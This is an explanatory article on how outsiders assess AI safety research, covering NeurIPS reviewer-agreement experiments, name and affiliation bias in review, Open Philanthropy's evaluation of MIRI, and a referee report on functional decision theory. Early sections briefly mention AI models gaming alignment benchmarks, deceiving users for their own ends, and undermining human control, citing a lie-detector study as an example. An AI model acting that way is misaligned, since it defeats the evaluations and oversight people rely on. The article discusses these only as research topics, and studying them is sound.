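# External review of AI safety research from independent researchers and small organisations

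## What external review is and how reliable it is

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Much of it comes from universities and the companies that build the systems, but a good part comes from small nonprofits and from independent researchers, who hold no post at a university, company laboratory or government institute. Both groups often publish first on preprint servers, or on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where readers discuss the work in the comments. No editor vets the work before it appears there. External review is the technical assessment of such work by competent people who did not produce it and do not answer to its authors.

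Two examples show the kind of work reviewers assess. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has argued that very different minds will tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts if they learn about the same world. If he is right, engineers might find recognisably human concepts inside an AI system. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published a scenario called AI 2027 and a mathematical model forecasting when AI systems would overtake the best human programmers. To judge Wentworth's claim, a reader needs a good deal of probability theory. To judge the forecast, a reader needs statistics, some knowledge of how researchers measure AI progress, and the patience to read simulation code. Most people who might act on either claim have none of these, and the few who do are usually busy with their own work.

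Specialists have trouble too. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that a model may do well on an alignment benchmark only because its training taught it to game the benchmark. Writing about AI companies and the groups that investigate them, she recommends that investigators publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can so that outside scientists can form their own views. A two-person project can probably publish its evidence more easily than a company can, since it has fewer secrets to protect, but someone still has to read it.

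### Correct, relevant, worth funding

Reviewers may assess whether a claim is correct, whether it is relevant to safety, or whether the work deserves funding. People often confuse these questions, but a paper that does well on one can easily do badly on another.

Suppose an independent researcher posts a paper about a lie detector for language models. She told a model to give 2,000 answers, half of them true and half false, and trained a small classifier on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. The classifier tells true from false 96% of the time on answers she had kept out of the training. A reviewer reruns her code and gets the same figure, so that claim is correct. But she also claims in the title that the method can catch deceptive AI, and the paper doesn't support this. The model gave false answers because a prompt told it to, and the data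 give no evidence that a model misleading its users for its own ends would show the same pattern. Whether to fund her is a separate question. A fund manager might pay for six months' work on unprompted deception because the code is clean and the next step is obvious, or might turn her down because better-equipped teams are already working on the problem. Conversely, a proof about when an AI system will accept being switched off may address a central safety problem but contain a false step.

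Conference review combines all this into one verdict. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the 2021 review form from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Reviewers discussed originality, quality, clarity and significance together, then gave a single overall score from 1 to 10. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and a reviewer who chose 3, "fairly confident", was stating that they had not carefully checked the mathematics or other details. Some journals separate correctness from importance. PLOS One, which the paper mentions as an alternative model, asks reviewers to assess technical correctness and leaves readers to judge importance.

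### What a reviewer can inspect

A proof should contain everything a reviewer needs to check it. The reviewer can go through the steps, look for unstated assumptions, and try small cases. In safety theory, the weak point is often in the definitions rather than in the proof. A theorem about agents that maximise a fixed utility function can be flawless but have little bearing on a trained neural network.

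With the code, data and model, a reviewer can rerun a study, change the random seed, check whether test questions leaked into the training set, and test whether a more mundane explanation could produce the same result. Without them, the reviewer can assess only a description of the study. NeurIPS has authors complete a checklist covering code and data, training details, error bars and computing resources, but they may answer "no". Beygelzimer and colleagues answered "no" for the data behind their own report because the data could identify the people involved.

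A forecasting model consists of equations, parameter values and many judgement calls. A reviewer can run it, trace each value to its source, vary the values to see how much the predicted date changes, and compare the curve with past data. Nobody can check the forecast itself until the predicted date has passed.

Conceptual arguments, which are common on the Alignment Forum, give reviewers the fewest concrete things to check. Reviewers can check whether the terms keep the same meaning throughout and whether the conclusion follows, look for counterexamples, and compare the argument with earlier literature. Two competent reviewers can do all of this and still disagree about whether a premise is plausible.

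Small projects can have their work reviewed in several ways. A journal editor sends the manuscript to a few specialists, who may go through more than one round of comments and revisions with the authors. A machine learning conference handles thousands of papers at once on a fixed schedule, then accepts or rejects each one. Both journals and conferences can reject a paper before full review (desk rejection). Funders' panels assess proposals and people more than finished results. On the forums, critics write post-publication reviews, which are public criticisms of work that has already appeared. They are mostly unpaid, though some schemes now offer pay. Other researchers may attempt a replication, repeating the study with the same or new models and data to see whether the result holds. An author can also ask a language model for a review, which is immediate and costs almost nothing.

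### How often two committees agree

Conference review is the best measured of these routes, because the organisers of NeurIPS have twice had two committees review the same papers. In 2014 they picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random, randomly split the reviewers into two committees, and had each committee judge those papers independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), written by that year's programme chairs, reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. The committees made the same decision on 123 papers, accepting 22 and rejecting 101, and disagreed on the other 43 (25.9%).

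The two committees disagreed on a quarter of the papers, and most of their agreement was on rejections, because most submissions are rejected. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common, so about half of the accepted list would have changed with different reviewers. Two committees that each accept papers at random with probability $p$ will disagree on a share $2p(1-p)$ of them, which is 37.5% at the 2014 experiment's acceptance rate of about 25%. The real committees did better than that, but many people in the field were surprised by how small the difference was.

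The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment on 882 papers without telling the committees. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, compared with the 35.1% expected by chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that 49.4% of the papers accepted by one committee were also accepted by the other, compared with 14.9% of the papers that one committee rejected. An acceptance therefore does carry information. The committees hardly agreed on which papers to select for talks and other special attention. They picked 29 and 25 of these, with 3 in common.

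Some of the disagreements were near misses. The conference's area chairs, who oversee the reviewers of a paper and recommend a decision, could mark a recommendation as one that might go up or down a grade. Counting these near misses as agreement lowers the 2021 disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. The experiment was also flawed because authors knew that their papers had two sets of reviews, and in 50 cases they replied only to the set with the higher scores, which may have skewed the results somewhat.

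Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the scores. They modelled the score that reviewer $j$ gave to paper $i$ as

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij},$$

where $f_i$ is the part that all reviewers of the paper share, $b_j$ is the general harshness or leniency of the reviewer, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's own opinion of that paper. On about 6,000 scores, the variances of the three parts came out at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once one corrects for harshness, the shared part makes up 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27) of the variation, or almost exactly half. The other half is personal opinion. That need not mean error, since reviewers also score novelty, on which competent people can reasonably differ.

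Reviewers still missed some errors. After the 2021 conference, the organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of the 203 papers on which the two committees had split, and received comments on 99 of them. In 48% of these responses, the chairs called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In other cases, the committees disagreed about how much the contribution was worth. But for some papers, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or close prior work. The conference eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because the organisers considered a flaw fatal. In two more cases, the committees could not agree on whether a flaw was fatal. These cases matter more than the 23% to an outside reader who wants to know whether a result is correct, because a full set of reviewers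 had read the paper and recommended it anyway.

Reviewers' scores also did not predict how often accepted papers were later cited. Among 414 accepted papers from 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found a correlation of 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among rejected papers that they traced to other venues, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

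Agreement between reviewers is also low outside machine learning. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 45 studies in which two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript correlated at 0.34 on average, with no better agreement in the natural sciences than in the humanities.

Nobody has published another duplicate run since 2021, but there is newer indirect evidence. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, uses public scores from 2017 to 2025 from ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Huang fitted a model that separates paper quality from reviewer noise, then simulated two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over the nine years, even though submissions grew about 24-fold. The method appears to underestimate disagreement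 somewhat. When Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers and assuming four reviewers per paper, it gave 21.9% disagreement, compared with 26.6% for the real committees. One likely reason is that the public scores date from after the reviewers' discussion, so the model counts some of the agreement reached there as paper quality.

Reviewers can now use language models, which might have made the older figures obsolete. The organisers of ICML 2026, a third large conference, randomly assigned reviewers to a permissive or a conservative policy on these tools. In the 940 papers that had reviews from both groups, the permissive policy led to slightly longer reviews and had little effect on scores, confidence or review quality, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). That comparison covers individual reviews, so it does not show whether whole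 committees now agree more or less than they did in 2021.

### Names and institutions

This kind of inconsistency affects all authors equally. An author without an affiliation also has to worry that reviewers will mark the work down because of who wrote it. That risk depends largely on whether reviewers know the authors' names, which they do in single-blind review but not in double-blind review.

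The organisers of WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining, compared single-blind and double-blind review. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly chose which reviewers could see names and affiliations, and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers who could and two who could not. They then used the blind reviewers' scores as a measure of a paper's quality and tested what else predicted a favourable score from a reviewer who could see the names. A famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable score by 1.63, a top-50 university by 1.58, and a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook) by 2.10. A paper with a 25% chance of a favourable score would therefore have about a 34% chance if it came from a top university and about a 41% chance if it came from a top company. The experiment ended before the reviewers'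 discussion, so it did not measure final decisions.

*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) details a weakness in the analysis. Two blind reviewers give only a rough measure of a paper's quality, and at WSDM their scores correlated at just 0.38. If papers from top universities are somewhat better on average, this measure captures only part of the difference, and the regression attributes the rest to the university's name, even if no reviewer cared about it. In simulations with no bias, the WSDM test could report a bias half the time or more, although its nominal false-alarm rate was 5%. The paper shows that the WSDM finding needs support from experiments with a cleaner design, but does not claim that the finding is false.

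*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided the problem by using a single paper, so quality could not vary. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42 citations. The editor of a finance journal invited more than 3,300 people to review it. The cleanest comparison is among 313 reviewers who accepted an invitation that named no author and then received the manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name, or no name.

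| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua (little known) | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |

The name affected reviewers' judgement of the paper's correctness as well as their overall recommendation. When rating whether the data supported the conclusions, reviewers who saw Inoua's name gave lower ratings than those who saw no name, and those who saw Smith's name gave higher ones, although they all read the same text.

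Huber and colleagues also named Inoua in some of the invitations, and the people who accepted those invitations were milder reviewers. When reviewers could self-select in this way, the unknown author's disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, though Smith's advantage remained. Smith and Inoua worked at the same institute at Chapman University, so the experiment tested the effect of fame but not of affiliation.

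In a newer field experiment, Uchida (2025) had each of 657 papers at an international academic conference read by two reviewers who saw the authors' identities and two who did not. Hiding identities significantly narrowed the gaps in scores and acceptances between students and other authors, and between lower- and higher-ranked institutions. Five years later, the papers that blind reviewers had selected were about as good as the others, judging by citations and publication. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* reports a less clear effect.

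### An author with no affiliation

None of these experiments isolates authors who have no institution. Tomkins and colleagues came closest, but they grouped unaffiliated authors with companies, governments and nonprofits, and found no significant difference between that group and academia. They also summarise an older experiment at the *American Economic Review*, which Rebecca Blank published in 1991, where authors outside academia did better when reviewers could see who they were. Government and central bank economists may account for that, so the result may not hold for people working without an institution. The claim that unaffiliated authors face a penalty is therefore inferred from the advantage that fame and prestigious institutions bring. That inference seems reasonable, but nobody has measured the size of any such penalty.

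If it holds, a double-blind venue is the better choice for such an author, and the large machine learning conferences are double-blind. However, preprints can reveal who wrote a paper. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) studied ICLR submissions scoring near the acceptance threshold. Where a preprint had already revealed the authors, papers with nobody from a top-25 institution were accepted 3.4 percentage points less often than others with the same scores. Where no preprint had done so, the gap was 0.2 points. An overall gap of 2.8 points appeared again in the 2026 submissions, which Ibrahim and colleagues had set aside in advance as a test. The study is observational, and authors who post preprints may differ from those who wait. The papers from less prestigious institutions also later received fewer citations, which gives no sign that they had met a higher standard,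 although prestige attracts citations too. Independent safety researchers mostly publish openly before they submit anywhere, so this gap would tend to count against them. A language model may not be a neutral reviewer either, since *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) found a strong affiliation bias there as well.

Still, 3.4 points is small compared with the inconsistency of the review process, in which half of all accepted papers would be rejected on a second review. An unaffiliated author whose paper NeurIPS rejects therefore learns little about the paper, and even less about whether the lack of an affiliation caused the rejection. The written reviews are more useful than the decision, because the author can check whether an alleged flaw is real.

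It is uncertain how well these figures apply to AI safety. The experiments covered web search, finance and machine learning in general, and standards differ even within one conference. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, compared ICLR papers on different topics that had received the same average score. Among 2026 submissions scoring about 5, acceptance rates for two topics typically differed by 6 percentage points, and the gap between topics near the top and bottom of the range was 15 points. Xu and colleagues note that theory, systems and empirical papers need different kinds of evidence. Safety research includes all three, along with forecasts and conceptual arguments, which are seldom submitted to conferences and have no comparable baseline.

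The experiments measured whether reviewers agree with one another and whether an author's name sways them. They didn't measure how often reviewers are right, because there were no known correct decisions to compare theirs with. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that choose papers by the number of references, whose decisions would be perfectly consistent without assessing the quality of the research.

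## How a funder and a journal judged the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Outsiders rarely get to read a funder's review of an organisation or a journal's referee report, but examples of both are public for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder in San Francisco, examined MIRI far more closely than a conference can examine any single paper. Twelve technical reviewers read MIRI's work, an Open Philanthropy staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand it, and the funder published its conclusions along with many of the reviews. A philosopher later published his referee report on a paper that two MIRI researchers had submitted to a journal, which rejected it.

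### What MIRI was trying to do

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years its staff mostly wrote and spoke about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research. By autumn 2016 it had seven technical research staff and an annual budget of about $1.75 million, according to *MIRI update and fundraising case* (2016) by Nate Soares, then its executive director. MIRI was outside mainstream academia and its work often fell between academic subfields, so few people were clearly qualified to evaluate it.

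In its main research programme, "agent foundations", MIRI studied how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions, ignoring limits on computing power. Soares explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that the researchers would imagine designing a safe AI system with, say, a computer the size of Jupiter, and look for the steps that nobody would know how to carry out even then. He thought these gaps mattered because he doubted that engineers could make a smarter-than-human system safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons.

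One of the gaps was logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about facts that follow from what a reasoner already knows but that it has not had time to work out. An outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gives the example of the statement that the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of π is 7. Nobody knows whether this is true, and a sensible person would give it a probability of about 1/10. But the definition of π determines the digit, so standard probability theory gives the statement a probability of either 0 or 1. A theory of logical uncertainty would permit the 1/10 while still constraining the probabilities, for example by requiring those of the ten possible digits to add up to 1. An AI system faces the same difficulty whenever it has to guess what a program will output before the program has finished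 running.

### Five results and twelve reviewers

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy:

1. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), a conference paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about a theorem prover, a program for building and checking proofs, that can reason about its own logic.
2. *Optimal Predictors*, an unpublished draft by Vadim Kosoy.
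3. *Inductive Coherence* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements in a way that respects the logical relations between them.
4. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, on learning statistical patterns in the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish.
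5. An unpublished result on "logical induction", which grew out of attempts to combine the advantages of the two Garrabrant papers.

All but the theorem-prover paper dealt with logical uncertainty. The funder asked for the selection to lean towards newer staff because it wanted to know whether an additional hire would contribute anything valuable. Another reason was to avoid a conflict of interest, since Paul Christiano, one of the funder's technical advisers, might have worked with MIRI on some of the older papers.

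MIRI had also submitted a paper on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory, which a leading AI conference accepted that year. Soares later wrote that the funder left it out because it did not meet other criteria. He had expected it to impress outside reviewers more than any of the papers they read. The five results were therefore not simply MIRI's best work by academic standards.

Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. The funder also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Three of the papers got two outside reviews each, but the theorem-prover paper got only one because the funder had trouble finding anyone with the right background.

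Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, gave the outside academics and the advisers different questions. In an email that Soares reproduces, he planned to ask the academics about the quality of the argument, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and their significance for understanding reasoning under limits on deduction. He asked the advisers, but not the academics, whether the work would reduce the risk from AI. The advisers also had to judge how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda, whatever they thought of that agenda.

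Daniel Dewey, the funder's program officer for AI risk, spent his 100 hours mainly on whether the agenda was relevant to safety, and talked with MIRI staff many times. After the reviews came in, he met for a full day with Beckstead, the executive director Holden Karnofsky and the advisers to discuss them. Few grants could justify this much work, least of all the small ones funders make to individual researchers.

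Logical induction got no outside review because MIRI had not written it up and had asked the funder to keep it confidential. Instead, MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano, who wrote reviews. MIRI considered it more impressive than its older work, but it had fewer reviewers than any of the other four.

Panel members Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and MIRI staff read the funder's write-up before publication. The verdict was critical, and these ties make it somewhat more credible, because the people closest to MIRI had every chance to make its case. The ties would be more worrying if the verdict had been very positive.

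### What the reviewers wrote

The funder published reviews of the three papers that were already public, without naming the reviewers. These include reviews from every outside reviewer of those papers and from the advisers who agreed to publication.

The theorem-prover paper did best. Gödel showed that a sufficiently strong, consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency. This is a problem for software that has to verify a new version of itself before installing it, if both versions rely on the same logic. Fallenstein and Kumar got around the problem with a tower of systems, each able to verify the one below. Their method assumes that very large infinite sets exist, and this assumption gets stronger with every level. If $n$ of these sets are enough to prove a formula inside the system, the formula is true provided that $n+1$ of them exist.

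The outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's collection called the result "an important milestone" and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on an actual self-updating program, and had apparently not built a working proof checker inside the logic, which the intended use would seem to require. An adviser found it the most impressive MIRI paper they knew of, but was "really unexcited about this as safety research". The adviser expected future AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped, so the problem would probably never arise.

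Neither outsider was enthusiastic about *Inductive Coherence*. One thought the theorems seemed correct but doubted they were useful. The algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially, and anyone who stops it early probably cannot tell how close the current estimate is to the final one. The same reviewer had glanced at a few other MIRI papers and wrote of the researchers, "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities". An adviser objected on safety grounds that the paper sets a standard for what a reasoner will eventually believe, given unlimited time. A system could meet that standard and still be certain of something false today, as long as it would correct the mistake later, while a system that failed the standard might be perfectly safe because it stays suitably unsure of whatever it cannot prove.

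The paper on delayed learning received the harshest reviews. One reviewer found that the proof of a lemma on which the main theorem depends wrongly treated a random quantity as fixed and relied on an unproven property of a sequence. The reviewer concluded that "the validity of the results cannot be established", but suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. The reviewer also found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power in a paper about the shortage of computing power.

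The two outside reviewers of this paper disagreed about how it related to earlier work. One believed that nobody else had considered unbounded delays. The other listed nine earlier works on learning from delayed feedback and pointed out that a theorem from 2013 already covered some unbounded cases. They also disagreed about how hard the work was. One thought that a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other estimated that it would take a postdoc or junior professor a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write out a correct proof. The errors in the lemma are better evidence than either estimate, because anyone with the training can check them.

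### The verdict and the money

Open Philanthropy called the work under review "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It considered the theorem-prover paper a notable exception and reported very mixed opinions on *Optimal Predictors*. The advisers compared the reviewed work as a whole to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years, and thought the same student with a supervisor would get substantially more done. This comparison covers only the reviewed results, which the funder had chosen partly to show what newer staff could do, though people have often quoted it as a rating of MIRI.

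The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems in MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. The funder called its low estimate of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought that versions of MIRI's approach could have significant value if pursued effectively.

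The funder had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this because of its doubts about the research, and gave $500,000 instead. Most of its reasons for giving anything had little to do with the five results:

- It was unsure of its own technical judgement. Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic, possibly because he understood MIRI's reasons better.
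- MIRI added researchers to a field with very few, and they worried about failures that others neglected.
- MIRI had begun a second agenda closer to machine learning, on which it had done too little for anyone to review.
- MIRI had helped to define the problem of giving AI systems the right values, and had written about it at length as early as 2001.
- Senior staff had put a great deal of time into the review.

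The funder admitted that one could argue for any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and it chose the amount it thought would "most accurately signal" its attitude. Its doubts about the research were the main reason it did not give three times as much, though a reader who saw only the size of the grant might have taken it for an endorsement of that research.

### What MIRI had predicted

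Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict their results to help the funder interpret them. For each paper, Soares estimated the probabilities of a "bad", "meh" or "good" reception from the outside reviewers. The table compares his forecasts with the actual receptions.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Strongly positive |
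| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Negative, with errors in a proof |

He was about right on the two Garrabrant papers. He also foresaw complaints that the delayed-learning paper ignored standard simplifications. But he gave the paper the reviewers liked best only a 10% chance of a good reception, and he had said he would be "quite surprised" if they found serious technical flaws.

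MIRI concluded more broadly from its forecasts that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If that is right, the reviews are nearly worthless as evidence of progress, because the reviewers would probably have been unimpressed either way. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first.

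Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, had offered a reason to expect this. In an email included in Soares's document, he argues that the ideas most useful for safety will turn out to have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hasn't spent years on the problem will think anybody could have come up with them. The argument has some merit, since posing a problem well can be harder than solving it. However, weak ideas also look simple, and the argument doesn't help an outsider tell the two apart. The warm reception of the theorem-prover paper also counts against it, because the reviewer readily appreciated the work, including the less obvious step of connecting an old technique in logic with self-updating software.

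In reply to the reviews, Soares agreed with "pretty much all" of the one by the reviewer who thought a graduate student could do the work in a day or two. He accepted that neither Garrabrant paper was compelling on its own, but said they were interesting because of how they fitted together. The obvious method for respecting logical relations and the obvious method for learning statistical patterns turned out to be incompatible, and the effort to reconcile them had led to logical induction. The outside reviewers could not have judged that, because they had not seen the logical induction result.

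He called the faulty proof "a bit lax" and reported that Taylor had posted clarifications, which supplied the missing property of the sequence and answered one other objection. In his reply, he did not mention the confusion between a random and a fixed quantity, for which the reviewer had already suggested a fix.

Soares clearly had the stronger argument on one point. The reviewer who found the errors had asked why the paper left out the simplest standard method, which averages the available predictors and gives more weight to those with a good record. Soares answered that the paper contains an example designed to make this method fail. Each coin toss in the example settles a long run of outcomes, and each run is much longer than the last, so the method ends up confidently predicting whatever the latest coin showed. The reviewer seems to have missed this example, although the review was one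 of the most careful in the collection.

On relevance, Soares did not think he and the advisers disagreed much about what early advanced AI systems would look like. He too expected that people would probably not understand the systems' reasoning well. But he was more pessimistic than the advisers about making such systems safe without that understanding, and more hopeful that basic research could steer the field towards systems people can understand. Refereeing the five results could not have settled either question. He promised to write more about both, and admitted that he found it very hard to convey the mathematical intuitions behind MIRI's choice of problems.

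In the comments on Soares's fundraising post, a critic named Gregory thought the comparison with a graduate student was harsh, given how the funder had picked the papers. But he found it a surprising error to submit technically unimpressive work when technical quality was what people doubted. He also rejected the idea that reviewers had lacked the time to understand the work. Two of the people involved had worked with MIRI, and one of them had spent 100 hours on the question, so he found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing. If even they could not see the value of the work, he wrote, MIRI began to look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

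Soares blamed a misunderstanding. He said he had meant his low forecasts as a warning that these papers were weak evidence of MIRI's technical ability. The funder thought he meant only that the outside reviews would be weak evidence, and it still gave weight to the advisers' reviews of the same papers. He also admitted that he had answered Dewey's questions badly until late in the process. This seems a believable explanation of why the wrong papers were reviewed, but it does not answer the critic's main point: MIRI wanted about $2 million a year from donors, most of whom would have far less than 100 hours to be persuaded.

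The critic bet $1,000 at even odds that the funder's next review would not be more favourable to MIRI's research, and he lost.

### One review and $3.75 million

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The grant paid $1.25 million a year, which was two and a half times the earlier rate and about half of MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the increase depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere.

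Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for paying more, and sooner than it had planned. By then it had made several other grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction, which Garrabrant and his colleagues had since written up. Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements. Garrabrant and his colleagues showed how to compute prices from which no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount. Many desirable properties follow from this single requirement, including those that the two earlier papers had pursued separately.

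The funder did not name the reviewer but described them as a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. It said that at least one of its close advisers rated the reviewer as outstanding, as did the machine learning community generally. Until then, the funder had found nobody who fitted this description so well and was so excited about MIRI's technical work.

The funder gave one anonymous review a lot of weight, which is open to question, but it concluded only that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A single enthusiast with the right background is better evidence for that claim than for the claim that the research is probably valuable, which most of the advisers still doubted. The funder also said that it would not generally make a comparable grant to any lab on this basis alone. It added the review to the case it had made in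 2016, which already included MIRI's early work on the problem and its unusual perspective.

But individual reviewers are noisy, as the NeurIPS scores showed, and a funder who consults enough of them will eventually find one who loves the work. If each qualified reader has a 10% chance of loving a result that isn't especially good, and the funder consults ten of them independently, the chance that at least one loves it is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Open Philanthropy's account of the grant does not give the number of people it consulted about logical induction, so outsiders can't correct for this effect.

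The three qualifications are less reassuring than they look. An interest in AI safety helps a reviewer judge relevance, but it probably also makes them more sympathetic. The other two are about reputation, and an outstanding machine learning researcher need not be an expert in mathematical logic. The funder also gave none of the reviewer's reasons, so in 2017 outsiders learned only that a well-regarded person had liked the paper. In 2016, anyone with the right training could look up the faulty lemma and see who was right.

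The review gave the funder a sensible reason to be less sure of its scepticism, and the funder used it in roughly that way. The review does less to explain how much the funder gave. In 2016 the funder had written that, after two years, further support would probably require a stronger and more easily evaluated case for relevance, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. It more than doubled its support after one year, even though the balance of opinion among its advisers still left it sceptical.

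Later grants depended less on technical review. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) describes a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years. The funder saw the pros and cons much as before, and its Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amount by aggregating its members' judgements. The write-up mentions no new assessment of MIRI's papers. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave another $7,703,750. These grants show continuing confidence in MIRI as an organisation, but they give outsiders almost no new evidence about whether logical induction or the rest of the agenda would make AI safer.

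### A philosophy journal and functional decision theory

MIRI's researchers had also been working on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. In October 2017, the month of the larger grant, Yudkowsky and Soares released *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes a replacement for the two leading theories, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) summarises how the three differ. Under EDT, an agent should choose the action that would be the best news. Under CDT, it should choose the action with the best effects. Under functional decision theory (FDT), it should choose the output of its own decision procedure that has the best effects everywhere that procedure is running, including in the head or computer of someone predicting what it will do.

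One can write all three in the same form, as the philosopher William MacAskill does in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). The value of an action $A$ is

$$V(A)=\sum_S P_A(S)\,U(A,S),$$

where $S$ ranges over the possible states of the world and $U(A,S)$ is how good the outcome is for the agent. The theories differ in $P_A(S)$. For EDT it is the probability of $S$ given that the agent does $A$. For CDT it reflects only what doing $A$ would bring about. For FDT it is the probability that $S$ would hold if the agent's decision procedure were to output $A$. MacAskill notes that this simplifies matters slightly, because FDT strictly evaluates outputs of a procedure and not actions.

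Blackmail shows how CDT and FDT differ. Suppose a woman has discovered a secret that would ruin a man, and she is deciding whether to demand money. If he refuses to pay, she will reveal it, which also harms her by exposing her as a blackmailer. She is very good at predicting what he would do. Under CDT, he should pay once the demand has arrived, because paying is better than being ruined. She can foresee this, so she makes the demand. Under FDT, he should ask what would happen if his decision procedure told him to refuse. Her prediction depends on that same procedure, so she would probably have foreseen the refusal and left him alone. He should therefore refuse, even after the demand has arrived.

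Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the paper for a journal he does not name. He recommended that the journal let the authors resubmit after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round of revision and still had serious problems. Schwarz thought this understandable, as highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. He also thought that a few more rounds of major revision could probably have made the paper publishable. He later published parts of his report because, as he explains in *On Functional Decision Theory*, the authors were well known outside academia and he wanted to show why their theory had trouble gaining acceptance among philosophers.

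He denied that the journal had turned the authors away as outsiders. In his view a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clear, find its place in the existing literature and support its claims with coherent arguments. This one, he wrote, passed only the first test:

- The authors sometimes described FDT as asking what would happen if the agent acted in a certain way, and sometimes as asking what would happen if the theory recommended it. These questions can have different answers.
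- They did not mention close predecessors, such as Justin Fisher's "disposition-based" decision theory and David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*.
- They treated CDT and EDT as if everyone agreed that both were faulty, and got some details of both wrong.
- They kept claiming that FDT "outperforms" its rivals without a neutral way of measuring performance.

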